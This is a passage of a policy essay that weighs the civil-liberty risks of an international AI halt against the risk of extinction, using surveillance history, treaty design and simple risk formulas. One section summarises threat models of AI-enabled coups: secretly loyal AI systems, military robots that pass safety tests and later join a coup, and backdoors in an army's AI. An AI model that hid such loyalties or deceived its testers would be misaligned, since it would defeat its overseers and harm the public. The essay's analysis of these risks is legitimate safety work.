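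The American telephone records programme shows how a power can grow in secret. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress passed the Patriot Act, whose Section 215 let investigators demand business records relevant to a terrorism case. The government later interpreted this as permission for the National Security Agency (NSA) to collect the records of nearly all Americans' phone calls. A secret court approved the programme and had to renew its order about every ninety days, as *PCLOB on NSA metadata collection* (2014) explains. It did so more than thirty times. Most people learned of the programme only when Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked the order in 2013.

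In January 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, called for an end to the NSA's bulk collection of telephone records. EPIC's *Oversight Board Calls for End of NSA Telephone Records Program* (2014) reports that the board unanimously found the programme had "not proven useful in identifying unknown terrorists or terrorist plots". A majority also concluded that Section 215 had never allowed it. A year later the government had still not followed the recommendation, according to the digital-rights group EFF. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015.

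The ninety-day limit did not stop the programme, because the people asking for renewal wanted to keep it and the court normally heard only from them. The people whose records the agency collected did not know about it, so they could not object. The thirty-day limit on emergency changes in MIRI's draft might be no more effective, because the draft's article on the technical body does not forbid the Director-General from reissuing the same change on the thirty-first day.

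States of emergency are another warning. *Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2020) covers sixty democracies between 1974 and 2016 and estimates that democracy was 75% more likely to decline when an emergency was in force. If a democracy had a 4% chance of declining in an ordinary year, for example, that would mean a 7% chance in a year with an emergency.

The size of the effect is uncertain. The first edition of the study, Lührmann and Rooney's *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), put it at 59%. A correlation also doesn't show that emergencies cause the damage. The 2019 edition compares emergencies to a fever, which can be a symptom of an illness and also make it worse. A leader who already wants to weaken the courts has a reason to declare an emergency. Writing for the political science site Good Authority, the researchers cite Hugo Chávez, who used a legislative emergency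 in 1999 to have Venezuela's constitution rewritten.

Hungary shows how one emergency can lead to another. In March 2020 its parliament let Prime Minister Viktor Orbán rule by decree indefinitely because of Covid, according to *Pandemic Backsliding*, a briefing from V-Dem, a research institute that measures democracy. The government ended that emergency within months but later declared others, first over Covid and then over the war in Ukraine.

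A treaty that parliaments ratify is different from a decree by one leader, so the 75% figure does not apply directly to a halt. The figure would be more relevant if governments adopted a halt in a panic after an AI disaster, when leaders could add unrelated powers to the emergency law.

### Limits that held and restrictions that ended

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has inspected nuclear sites for more than sixty years without becoming a world police force, but its powers have grown. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had hidden a nuclear weapons programme from them. In 1997 the agency's board approved an additional protocol that lets inspectors look for undeclared material and interview the people who run a site. By June 2025 the protocol applied in 144 countries. Each government decided separately whether to accept it, and the inspections still concern nuclear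 material.

The Chemical Weapons Convention includes a strong inspection power that no member is publicly known to have used since the convention took effect in 1997. Any member can demand a "challenge inspection" anywhere in another member's territory, and it goes ahead unless three-quarters of the 41 countries on the executive council vote against it within 12 hours. Investigators from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons concluded that Syrian forces used chemical weapons after Syria had joined the convention, but even then other members relied on other kinds of inquiry.

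This record can ease worries about scope creep, but it should not reassure supporters of a halt. A power may stay within its limits because governments are reluctant to use it, and if they left an AI treaty's powers unused in the same way, they might fail to catch a secret project.

Outside control does not always prevent the misuse of inspections either. In the 1990s the United Nations sent teams to find and destroy Iraq's weapons, and American officials acknowledged in 1999 that US spies had worked undercover on those teams. MIRI's draft would give both the United States and China everything the technical body learns, which would make this kind of misuse easier. But each country would also see what the other could learn, so both would have a reason to protect their own secrets.

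The United States loosened its controls on encryption. It moved most civilian encryption off its list of military goods in 1996 and let companies export most ordinary products from 2000. Researchers had sued, companies had complained that foreign competitors were selling strong encryption while they could not, and the growth of the internet had given millions of people a reason to want encryption. A global AI halt would remove the pressure from foreign competitors, because it would bind those competitors too.

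The end of the recombinant DNA moratorium is the most encouraging case. In July 1974 leading biologists asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms. The Asilomar conference of February 1975 replaced the moratorium with safety guidelines that still barred some work, such as copying DNA from highly dangerous germs. The US government turned the guidelines into rules in 1976 and relaxed them as scientists learned more. But biologists could study the danger with weakened bacteria in sealed laboratories, a few experiments at a time. Nobody has an equally safe way to study a superintelligence, so evidence that AI development could safely resume might come much more slowly.

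| Power or restriction | What it covered | Who could resist it | End date | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear secrecy | Information on nuclear weapons and materials | Publishers, in court | None | Still in force after 80 years |
| US telephone records | Nearly all Americans' calls | Almost nobody, while it was secret | Every 90 days | Renewed for years, then ended after a leak |
| Encryption controls | Software that protects data | Researchers, companies and customers | None | Mostly lifted |
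| DNA moratorium | A few kinds of experiment | The scientists it restricted | Until a planned conference | Replaced within a year |
| IAEA inspections | Nuclear material | Each government, and a board of 35 countries | None for most members | Grew, but stayed with nuclear material |
| Chemical weapons inspections | Toxic chemicals | Each government, and a council of 41 countries | None | Strongest power apparently never used |

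The end date turns out to matter less than one would expect. The phone records order had the shortest term but lasted for years, while the two inspection systems have no general end date yet have stayed close to their purpose. The restrictions that shrank had opponents who knew about them, were burdened by them and had some way to act. Inspectors also have less room to widen their job when they are checking something physical, such as uranium, than something vague, such as information relevant to terrorism.

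About seven famous cases, counting states of emergency, are too few to establish a general rule. Measures that governments quietly dropped rarely become famous, so this list may exaggerate how often powers last. The failures of secret programmes may also stay hidden. None of these cases involved inspectors with AI tools that could read millions of messages cheaply, and none gave two rival superpowers joint control over a technology that both wanted. The cases are more useful for identifying weak points in a treaty than for predicting how long it would last.

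### Two great powers with vetoes

MIRI's draft is fairly narrow where its rules count chips and operations, but less so where they restrict research. MIRI acknowledges in its notes that the draft's definition of AI may be too broad and needs refining to clearly exclude harmless software such as spellcheckers. The definition of an AI chip may also include hardware built for other purposes. The technical body could widen the definition of restricted research, subject to the Council's veto. As methods improved, it would have good reasons to do so, which would make the expansion harder to resist than if officials were greedy for power.

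Outside review is the weakest part. The Council would review its own members' use of force. Only governments could bring a dispute, so a researcher who thought the technical body had wrongly banned her work would have to persuade her country's government or courts. The notes also suggest borrowing a rule from intelligence agencies, under which nobody may pass shared information to others, "potentially even oversight bodies", without permission from the agency that supplied it. In a halt, that rule could keep a watchdog like the American privacy board from finding out what inspectors were doing.

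Scher and colleagues say their Council emulates the IAEA's board. But that board has 35 member countries, none of which has a veto, while their Council would start with two countries that both do. Whether rivalry protects anyone depends on what the rules do when the two disagree:

| Decision | What happens if the United States and China disagree |
|---|---|
| Ending the halt by amendment | The halt continues |
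| Creating a new power by amendment | The new power does not take effect |
| Changing a limit permanently, up or down | A single veto keeps the old limit |
| Emergency change by the Director-General | It applies for 30 days, then lapses |
| Inspecting a suspected secret project | No challenge inspection takes place |
| Removing the Director-General | The Director-General serves out the term |
| Leaving the treaty | Either country can leave with 12 months' notice, on strict conditions |

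The veto therefore blocks expansion of the powers as well as their repeal. If American voters elected a president who believed that AI had become safe, China could keep the halt in place by refusing to amend the treaty. It could also demand something unrelated in return for agreeing, such as lower tariffs or concessions over Taiwan. The United States could do the same to China.

A country acting alone could get out of the halt only by withdrawing, and it would lose its large AI clusters and its advanced chip-making equipment. Scher and colleagues mention ways to make withdrawing harder still, such as a switch in each country's chips that would let the other country turn them off. These measures would make a halt more stable, even if the halt were a mistake.

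Rivals also check each other only where their interests differ. China would probably veto a rule that gave American inspectors access to its army's computers. It would have much less reason to veto a rule that let both governments question more researchers or block the publication of more papers. Both might also like a treaty that kept every other country's AI behind their own. The veto would protect the two governments more than their citizens, and would barely protect other countries.

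Reversing the default could change this, so that the restrictions lapsed every few years unless both countries renewed them. A veto would then end the halt instead of prolonging it. But either country could threaten to end it, just as any one of Buterin's three signing bodies could threaten to shut down the world's industrial AI chips. A government that thought it would win a race could decline to renew. Any default rule has to accept a greater risk either that a halt lasts too long or that it ends too soon.

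Governments could reduce the problem by treating the powers separately. The ceiling on training could stay until both countries agreed to raise it, since it directly restricts only a few large developers. Powers over individuals, such as interviews, tracking of employment and bans on publishing, could expire every three years unless national legislatures voted to renew them after a public report by an independent body. The phone records case suggests that the public report matters more than the expiry date. Supporters of a halt would have to accept that a legislature might let the research ban expire, after which the ceiling would become less effective as methods improved.

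### If the treaty collapsed first

Agreements between rival great powers have often ended sooner than the signatories hoped. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 and the 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles both had unlimited duration, but the United States withdrew from the first in 2002 and the second in 2019. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 ended after Japan gave notice, and New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, has expired. These examples count against the fear that a halt run by two rivals would last forever.

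Gan (2026) argues in *Agreements Have a Clock* that an AI pause could be even more fragile. In the model, two countries pause research when one is six months ahead, but their computing power keeps doubling every six months. If the trailing country secretly restarts its research, it can use all the chips it has added at home since the pause began. Catching up with the leader's frozen frontier would take it 12 months at the start of the pause, but only 5.7 months after 24 months.

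The other country has to notice cheating and respond within the catch-up time, so it must spend more on monitoring as that time shrinks. In Gan's example, cheating becomes too tempting and monitoring too expensive once the catch-up time drops below 6.9 months, about 19 months into the pause. Cooperation can last about 25 months if both countries also carry out verified safety research, and about 32 if monitoring costs half as much. If monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement never becomes worthwhile.

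These dates come from an illustrative scenario, not from measurements of the United States and China, so month 19 is not a reliable date for planning. The mechanism is still plausible, and it matters for longer proposals. Plan A from the AI Futures Project, for instance, has the two countries agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause at the level of top human experts in 2035 and restart in 2040. MIRI's draft could slow this process by capping AI chip production. It would then rely more on inspectors in chip factories and on limits to chip research, so making the halt last longer would again restrict freedom more.

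The collapse of a treaty would not automatically end the powers created to enforce it. If the United States and China fell out after two years, each country's laws against restricted research would remain until its legislature repealed them. Enforcement agencies would still have their lists of chip owners and AI researchers. Governments in a renewed race would have a new reason to want those lists, which would show whom to recruit and whose work to keep secret. A national law could require the agency to close and delete its records when the treaty ended, but the draft has no provision for this.

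Habits may also outlast the laws. The 2023 critic of long pauses pointed out that eastern Germans still vote differently from western Germans, decades after reunification, and suggested that a harsh enough halt could have a similar effect on political culture. Forty years of dictatorship is far more drastic than supervision of data centres. The comparison would become relevant if governments had spent decades monitoring home computers and reading people's requests to AI systems, because a generation would then have grown up without knowing anything else.

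## Whether liberty would be safer without a halt

If governments rejected a halt, more capable AI would change how much power governments and companies hold over people, and people would not simply keep the freedoms they have now. The liberty cost of a halt is the difference between how free people would be with one and without one, so the future without one needs the same scrutiny as the inspectors and research bans that would enforce a halt.

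### One to ten people

Scher and colleagues answer the charge that their treaty would enable authoritarian rule by comparing it with what they expect without a halt. They expect a private company, possibly working with government agencies, to build the first superintelligence with little public oversight. If it obeyed its makers, perhaps one to ten people would control it, and it might give them unmatched economic, military and technological power. Little would stop them from making their rule permanent. A halt would prevent this while it lasted and give people time to design institutions for governing such a technology.

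Scher and colleagues suggest guarding against abuse of a halt's powers by having several countries share the controls, defining each power narrowly in law, and having authorities publish what they do. They also point out that a halt would partly build on existing powers, since US agencies already conduct extensive surveillance, including of Americans. A critic could reply that a new register of chips and researchers is more dangerous in the hands of a government that already watches its citizens.

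The reply applies only to a superintelligence that obeys somebody, and MIRI thinks nobody is on track to build one. Suppose developers build a superintelligence, and whoever controlled it would have a 30% chance of using it to rule permanently. If the developers have a 50% chance of controlling it, the chance of permanent rule is 0.5 × 0.3, or 15%. Someone as pessimistic as MIRI might put the chance of control at 5%, which makes the chance of permanent rule only 1.5%. People who expect alignment to succeed should therefore worry about permanent rule much more than MIRI should, and they are the least likely to support a halt.

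The figure of one to ten people is a guess. Today the head of an AI company answers to a board and the courts, and depends on employees who could resign or talk to journalists. A group that small could hold that much power only if AI did the work of nearly everyone whose help they now need.

### Rulers who need fewer helpers

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought describe how this could happen. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. The leaders of an AI company could secretly make its systems loyal to themselves. Military robots running those systems could then pass every safety test and later take part in a coup. Or a few senior people could keep the strongest AI abilities in hacking, weapons design and persuasion to themselves until nobody could resist them.

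Soldiers and police officers limit what a government can do. According to *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a government can't do too much harm to the part of the population its security forces come from, because those forces might overthrow it or let others do so. Individual officers can also refuse orders. AI would weaken both limits and might let a state predict protests and shut them down before they put any pressure on it.

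AI could make a coup easier by reducing the number of people who must agree to it. Suppose a president needs ten commanders to support a coup, and each has an independent 50% chance of agreeing. The chance that all ten agree is 0.5^10, or about 0.1%. If AI did the work of eight of them, the chance would be 25%. Real commanders watch what the others do, so their choices aren't independent, but a plot that needs fewer people is still easier to organise and keep secret.

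Workers are another check on rulers. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) cites research suggesting that factory jobs made democracy more likely, because workers could organise in large numbers and rulers had much to lose by suppressing them. If AI did most of the work, a general strike would hurt a ruler much less.

The plotters do not have to hold public office. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a scenario in which an executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to their company's next AI system and gradually use it to gather power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that insiders or hackers could take over an army's AI, for example through a backdoor (a hidden way into the system). An automated army would therefore be dangerous even under an honest government.

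All of this concerns systems more capable than today's, so we can't judge from past coups how likely it is. If the forecasts are right, a halt on general AI would block much of the danger. But MIRI's draft would let people keep developing specialised AI, such as self-driving cars. A government could apparently use the same freedom to improve its patrol drones or face-recognition software, which can replace many police officers without general intelligence.

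### Too much state or too little

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson picture liberty as a narrow corridor between a state so strong that it suppresses society and one too weak to keep order or protect anyone's rights. Drawing on this idea, Bullock and colleagues fear that advanced AI could push countries out of the corridor on either side.

AI strengthens the state by making it easier to watch people. Police who now look through camera footage after a crime could have a model watch every camera all the time. Governments could then punish small offences that they now overlook, even under laws that are tolerable only because nobody enforces them fully. Bullock and colleagues call this "perfect enforcement" and give the example of Tesla, which in 2022 had to recall an update to its driving software. The software had learned from human drivers, who often roll slowly through a stop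 sign when the junction is empty. This is illegal, but police officers can choose to overlook it. Once software did it, regulators could see it every time.

Existing models may already be good enough for mass surveillance. A language model needs roughly two operations per weight to read one token, a piece of text a little shorter than a word. Suppose a government wanted a model that uses 10 billion weights at a time to read everything that 300 million people wrote and received, at 5,000 words, or about 7,000 tokens, per person per day. It would need

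300 million × 7,000 × 2 × 10^10 ≈ 4.2 × 10^22

operations a day. An H100 running at a third of its full speed does about 2.9 × 10^19 a day, so some 1,450 chips would be enough. At the 2025 price they would cost about $45 million. The government would still have to get hold of the messages, which encryption makes difficult, and deal with a huge number of false alarms. But the computing is cheap, and a halt that let people keep using existing models would let governments keep using them too.

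AI could also make the state too weak. People could use it to set up complicated financial structures, hide their communications or invent false identities, and billions of AI agents could do more business than officials could follow. Bullock and colleagues expect an arms race between those who want to make society easier for the state to see and those who use AI to stay hidden. Tools for hiding from the state would give more freedom to people with good reason to fear the police but less to people whom criminals rob or threaten, and frightened voters might ask for much harsher policing.

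### The case for letting power spread

Critics of a halt can accept these dangers and still think competition is the best protection. A company could seize power only with a lead that nobody else could close, and so far the leads have been short. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open models, whose weights anyone can download, were about four months behind the best closed ones. If a company's AI learned to break into banks, defenders elsewhere would soon have a similar AI to protect the banks. Davidson and his co-authors also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that a secret loyalty in one product would not be enough to seize power.

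Under the halt in MIRI's draft, nobody could train a new open model with more than 10^24 operations, so developers of open models could no longer follow the leaders by training larger ones. Companies would keep whatever advantage their unreleased models gave them, unless others matched it with less computing.

Governments would also gain sole power to permit large-scale computing. A newspaper or human-rights group that wanted to run AI on more than 16 H100s would have to use a facility that inspectors could order to shut down, while the same country's army might face lighter checks. Citizens could still use existing models to search official records or understand their legal rights, but the state would have far more chips for watching them. A halt might also slow progress in protecting privacy. Bullock and colleagues hope that advanced AI will help produce better encryption and systems that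 analyse private data without reading it.

This is a strong case as long as progress stays gradual. If two rivals improve along the same curve, one four months behind the other, and capability doubles every two years, the leader is always about 12% ahead (2^(4/24) ≈ 1.12). If AI began to improve itself and capability doubled every two months, the same four months would make the leader four times as capable, or 16 times with a doubling every month. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also uses two groups on one growth curve to explain how a temporary economic lead might become permanent.

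The four-month estimate also compares only models that companies have released. A company that used its newest model in secret for six months before releasing it would be about ten months ahead of the open ones. Open models spread knowledge of how to build AI more evenly than they spread power, because a person with an open model and one graphics card can't compete with a company that runs 100,000 copies of the same model.

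### Which way power moved in 2026

In 2026, power in the United States moved towards a few AI companies and the president's officials, mostly without new laws. In September OpenAI limited the full hacking abilities of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). This makes it harder for criminals to misuse those abilities, but it also gives a few people exclusive access to a powerful capability, which Davidson and his co-authors describe as one route to a coup. OpenAI could reduce that danger by sharing access with several independent bodies, though each extra body would make a leak more likely.

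On 29 September the White House announced an executive order on AI and an accord with leading AI companies. The companies agreed to internal and external reviews of their work, but the accord is voluntary, according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

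Five days later, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy on AI. The force reports to the president and his chief of staff (ETV Bharat, *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'*, 2026). So the official who oversees America's intelligence agencies now also coordinates federal policy on a technology that makes surveillance cheap. Clayton opposes a pause because other countries are continuing to develop AI.

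The new force does not yet look like the start of a surveillance state. According to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, it has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, and its charter calls for ways to strengthen the government's response to incidents under agencies' existing legal powers. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Clayton may let AI companies set up their own body to write safety and security standards. That would give the companies more power over their own supervision.

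The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*, it will coordinate criminal and civil cases involving AI, recommend enforcement priorities and advise on legislation. When the task force asks, prosecutors should notify it of new AI investigations, and again before they bring charges or settle a case. ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse* reports that one of its leaders said the department would press companies to maintain safeguards over how their systems behave. The task force could help catch an executive who misused a model. It could also help a president protect friendly companies and go after critical ones, because a few of his appointees would know about cases early.

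Voters remain a check on all this. Democrats had just won the midterm elections when *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026) appeared, and they will take control of Congress next year.

A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows how far a company can restrain a government. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "any lawful purpose", but Anthropic refused to lift its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. It argued that today's models are not reliable enough to make lethal decisions alone. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then labelled the company a supply chain risk, which kept it out of certain military contracts. In August a federal judge ruled that this was unlawful retaliation (TechRadar, *'Illegal and baseless'*).

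On 25 September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic, as Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports. *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), from the conservative outlet PJ Media, explains how this ruling and the August one could both stand. The August case concerned a law aimed mainly at malicious adversaries, while the appeals court applied a broader law that covers anyone able to disrupt a technology. The majority accepted that Claude might refuse a lawful military task. The court also decided that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for rejecting the contract terms, not for the company's public statements.

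Both sides can use this case. Anthropic openly refused the government, sued it and won in one court, which would be impossible under a tyranny. But the Pentagon can now look for a supplier with fewer scruples, and other companies have seen what can happen to a company that refuses. Competition makes it more likely that some company will refuse a government, but also that the government can find another that won't.

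A halt would not settle the dispute, because the Pentagon could still demand unrestricted use of existing models. A halt would probably keep fully autonomous weapons unreliable for longer, which would give officers a practical reason to keep humans in charge. However, companies would need inspectors' approval to keep their data centres running, so an official who wanted to punish a company could threaten its whole business, not just its military contracts. The Commerce Department's order in June, which made Anthropic switch off its most capable models, suggests that this threat is realistic even without a halt.

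### When a halt would leave people freer

One way to compare the two futures is to ask how likely each is to end in lasting tyranny, meaning oppressive rule over much or all of the world that its subjects have little prospect of ending. Let N be the chance of this without a halt, and H the chance that the halt's own powers would bring it about. Part of the original danger would return when the halt ended or collapsed, so let s be the share of N that remains. For small probabilities, a halt makes lasting tyranny less likely if

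H + sN < N, or H < (1 − s)N.

If N is 10% and half of it would remain under a halt, the halt's own powers must carry a risk below 5% for a halt to be favoured. If N is 1%, the limit is 0.5%. Nobody has good estimates of these numbers, but the formula shows which beliefs favour a halt.

N would have to be fairly large. For that, AI would soon have to let a few people rule without the cooperation of soldiers, officials and workers, and the leaders would have to be able to pull ahead too fast for rivals and open models to catch up. The leaders would also have to be able to control their AI, because otherwise nobody would be in a position to rule.

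Governments would also have to use the time well, for example by requiring military AI to obey the law instead of one commander, and by testing it for secret loyalties. If they did nothing, s would be close to 1 and the halt would only postpone the danger. Finally, H would have to stay small, which is much more plausible if inspectors monitor only data centres and a few thousand specialists than if they also have to watch home computers.

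A halt would leave people less free if AI progress were about to slow anyway, or if rivals stayed close enough to keep each other in check. People would then have given up some privacy and freedom to publish to prevent a tyranny that was never likely. A halt would also leave people less free if existing models are already enough to run a police state, because the government would keep those models and gain a register of who owns chips and who does AI research.

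People's answers may also depend on where they live. In a democracy with working courts, the halt's inspectors would be a new intrusion, but citizens would have some means of resisting them. People in China have far fewer ways to resist their government, and MIRI's draft would give that government a veto over the halt's rules. They might still benefit if the halt kept their government from getting much stronger AI to use against them.

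Governments could reduce H by using the same treaty to limit their own use of AI. Inspectors already checking data centres could also check that nobody was using the chips to monitor whole populations, and armies and intelligence agencies could face the same inspections as universities. But both the United States and China would have to agree to this, and in 2026 the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic rather than accept a ban on mass domestic surveillance in a contract.

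## How to weigh lasting tyranny against human extinction

A halt could make lasting tyranny more likely and still be worth having, if it removed enough of the risk of extinction. To compare the two disasters, people need to measure both on one scale. The simplest way is to count extinction as a loss of 1 and everything else as a share of it. A halt is then better than no halt when

(p0 − p1) > t(q1 − q0) + c.

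- p0 is the chance of human extinction without the halt, and p1 the chance with it.
- q0 is the chance of lasting tyranny without the halt, and q1 the chance with it.
- t is how bad lasting tyranny would be as a share of how bad extinction would be. At 0.5 it is half as bad, and above 1 it is worse.
- c is every other cost of the halt on the same scale, such as medical discoveries that come later, or the privacy people lose to inspectors even if no tyranny follows.

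The expected loss is p0 + tq0 without a halt and p1 + tq1 + c with one, where p is the probability of extinction, q is the probability of lasting tyranny, t is how bad tyranny would be relative to extinction, and c is the halt's other costs. The halt has the lower expected loss when the extinction risk it removes, p0 − p1, is greater than the extra risk of tyranny weighted by its badness, t(q1 − q0), plus the other costs, c.

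### Three worked cases

Nora Belrose supplied two of these numbers in a comment under her post *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023). She guessed that if governments succeeded in enforcing a global pause, the chance of tyranny would be 30 to 40%. She put the existential risk from a failure to align AI at only 1 to 2%. Take 35% and 2%, and assume that the halt would remove all the extinction risk, that there would be no tyranny without it, and that it would have no other costs. The halt is better only if

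0.02 > 0.35t, or t < 0.057.

On Belrose's figures, the halt is justified only if lasting tyranny is less than about 6% as bad as extinction. She calls permanent tyranny an existential catastrophe in its own right, so on those figures she is right to oppose the halt.

If the chance of extinction is instead 10%, the level MIRI considers unacceptable, and nothing else changes, the limit rises to 0.10 ÷ 0.35, or about 0.29. Someone who thinks lasting tyranny is a quarter as bad as extinction should support this halt, and someone who thinks it is a third as bad should oppose it.

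In the third case, the halt makes tyranny less likely, perhaps because it stops a few people from using AI to seize power. If the chance of tyranny fell from 10% to 8%, the right side of the rule would be −0.02t, which is negative, so the halt would be the better choice however bad tyranny was.

Belrose's 35% depends on what enforcement would look like. David Manheim asked her whether she meant a new international body with military powers that stopped chip production, or an ordinary treaty with inspections by several parties. She replied that she gave some weight to the ordinary treaty, but thought a pause would very likely need global governance, which accounted for most of her tyranny risk. Manheim also pointed out that states have mostly contained nuclear weapons without creating a world dictatorship. If an ordinary treaty carried a 5% risk of tyranny, the limit in the first case would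 be 0.4 instead of 0.06. Belrose's 1 to 2% also leaves out other ways AI might kill everyone, such as by helping somebody make a plague, and a halt would prevent some of those too.

### How much the estimates are worth

Estimates of the risk run from well under 1% to near certainty. The lowest in the table comes from superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events, in a 2022 forecasting tournament that also included AI specialists. The philosopher Toby Ord gave about one in ten for the next century in *The Precipice* (2020). The last column shows the value of t below which a halt would be the better choice if it removed all of the estimated risk but brought a 35% chance of tyranny.

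| Source | Chance of extinction or a similar disaster | Halt wins if t is below |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.38% by 2100 | 0.01 |
| Belrose, 2023 | 1 to 2% | 0.03 to 0.06 |
| AI specialists, 2022 | 3% by 2100 | 0.09 |
| Survey of AI researchers, 2023 | 5% (median) | 0.14 |
| Ord, 2020 | 10% in a century | 0.29 |
| Yoshua Bengio | 20% | 0.57 |
| Dario Amodei | 10 to 25% | 0.29 to 0.71 |
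| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | Near certainty, if anyone builds superintelligence | Almost 3 |

These numbers are weak evidence. Some cover only extinction, while Amodei's covers anything going badly wrong for civilisation. Most of the people who gave them also don't say what they assume about regulation. A forecaster who expects governments to step in will give a lower number, but p0 should be the risk if they don't.

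The forecasters also have no record of predicting extinctions, and their record on AI is poor. In 2022, the typical superforecaster expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the typical specialist expected it in 2030. AI systems reached that level in 2025. After months of debate, the two groups' estimates of extinction risk still differed by a factor of about eight.

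Estimates also depend on how the question is worded. Researchers in the 2023 survey gave a median probability of 5% that AI would cause extinction or something similarly permanent, but 10% that losing control of AI would cause it. Losing control of AI is only one way that AI could cause such an outcome, so the second probability cannot be higher than the first. Only about 15% of the researchers contacted replied.

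### Why a world tyranny might not end

There are fewer estimates for tyranny, and the best-known ones come from a single chapter, the economist Bryan Caplan's "The Totalitarian Threat" in Bostrom and Ćirković's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). Caplan asked whether the worst regimes of the twentieth century were bound to end or ended by luck.

He thinks luck played a large part. Nazi Germany lasted less than thirteen years, but it took foreign armies to end it. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and their systems were most secure while millions of their subjects were starving. Change came from successors who no longer wanted to sacrifice lives and wealth. Khrushchev released most of the slave labourers, Deng let farmers run their own land, and Gorbachev lost control of his moderate reforms.

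According to Caplan, these leaders softened mainly because their countries had freer neighbours. Senior officials could see that people abroad were richer and happier, and they lost faith in their own system. A regime could cut itself off, as North Korea has done, but then it would stop learning from the rest of the world and fall behind, until its neighbours could remove it at little risk to themselves.

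A totalitarian world government would have no freer neighbour to make its officials doubt the system, and no rival to conquer it if it stagnated. Caplan adds that a few totalitarian states could be nearly as stable, as in Orwell's *1984*, because the officials of each would see only misery like their own. The more independent countries there are, the greater the chance that one of them liberalises and makes the others look bad. A treaty run by the United States and China would leave other countries in existence. That is a real protection, but it would be weaker if both powers became dictatorships and could punish any country that defied them.

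Caplan worries less about surveillance than about technologies that would solve the problem of succession, such as brain scans that expose doubters, genetic screening for obedience, or medicine that keeps a dictator alive indefinitely. He argues that totalitarian governments could already keep a nation in fear by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year, and that the real threat to them was hidden doubters inside the party. AI is not on his list of dangerous technologies, but an AI that carried out a dead ruler's wishes would belong there. If he is right, the inspectors enforcing a halt could help a tyranny begin but would do little to make it permanent.

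Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last at least a thousand more. His estimate drops to 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not fall, and rises to 25% if only one country remains. He admits that these are guesses, but they show that he thinks the risk depends heavily on the number of independent countries. On his figures, a halt that put all countries under a single government would raise the risk of tyranny by about 25 points. At a 10% extinction risk, that halt would be better than no halt only if tyranny were less than 0.4 times as bad as extinction. A halt that left countries separate would add almost nothing to the risk of tyranny, so it could be better than no halt even if tyranny were far worse than extinction.

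Other guesses are lower than Belrose's 30 to 40%. Caplan's is lower even though it assumes a world that already has only one government. The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, published an estimate that global totalitarianism within a century or two would be "far less than 50%" likely even under a world government. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, from 80,000 Hours, puts the overall risk below 1%, based on what it calls a highly simplified calculation. Belrose may be right that modern technology makes the danger greater than it looked in 2008, but she gave no calculation.

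Caplan warns that exaggerated fears of doom could become an excuse for world government, but accepts that if humanity really is doomed without decisive action, "a small probability of totalitarianism is the lesser evil". Later that year, he wrote on Econlib (2008) that he had never lost a night's sleep over his own scenario, and that of all the dangers in the book, only nuclear war gave him pause. He was judging the AI of 2008, so his view is little evidence about the danger now.

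### How bad tyranny would be compared with extinction

Ord counts three kinds of existential catastrophe: extinction, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, and an unrecoverable dystopia. He defines the last as a world "locked into a terrible form, with little or no value". In an interview with the Los Angeles Review of Books, he described one such dystopia as "a world in chains", in which a totalitarian regime has gained global power and enslaved people. If such a world has almost no value, t is close to 1 by definition, and a halt is the worse option in both of the first two cases above.

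Ord also distinguishes dystopias that nobody wants, those that a few people force on the rest, and those that most people are happy with. A halt could conceivably lead to the third kind. If people grew so used to the halt that they never let anyone resume AI development, humanity might give up most of what it could have become, even if nobody were oppressed.

But many oppressive governments do not fit Ord's definition. Under most of them, people still marry, raise children and enjoy music. Caplan distinguishes totalitarian regimes, which try to control nearly everything, from authoritarian ones, many of which provide reasonable prosperity and happiness. A worldwide authoritarian government would be a disaster for liberty, but its t might be well below 1 even if it lasted as long.

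How long the tyranny lasted matters at least as much. A rough formula for t multiplies the share of a life's value that tyranny takes away by the share of future human life lived under it. Suppose humanity would otherwise survive for 100,000 years with a steady population, and tyranny halves the value of each life. Suppose also that the regime has the same chance of falling in every century, and that people recover completely once it does.

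| Chance that the regime falls in any century | Average length in years | t |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 0.005 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.05 |
| 0.1% | 63,000 | 0.32 |
| 0 | 100,000 | 0.5 |

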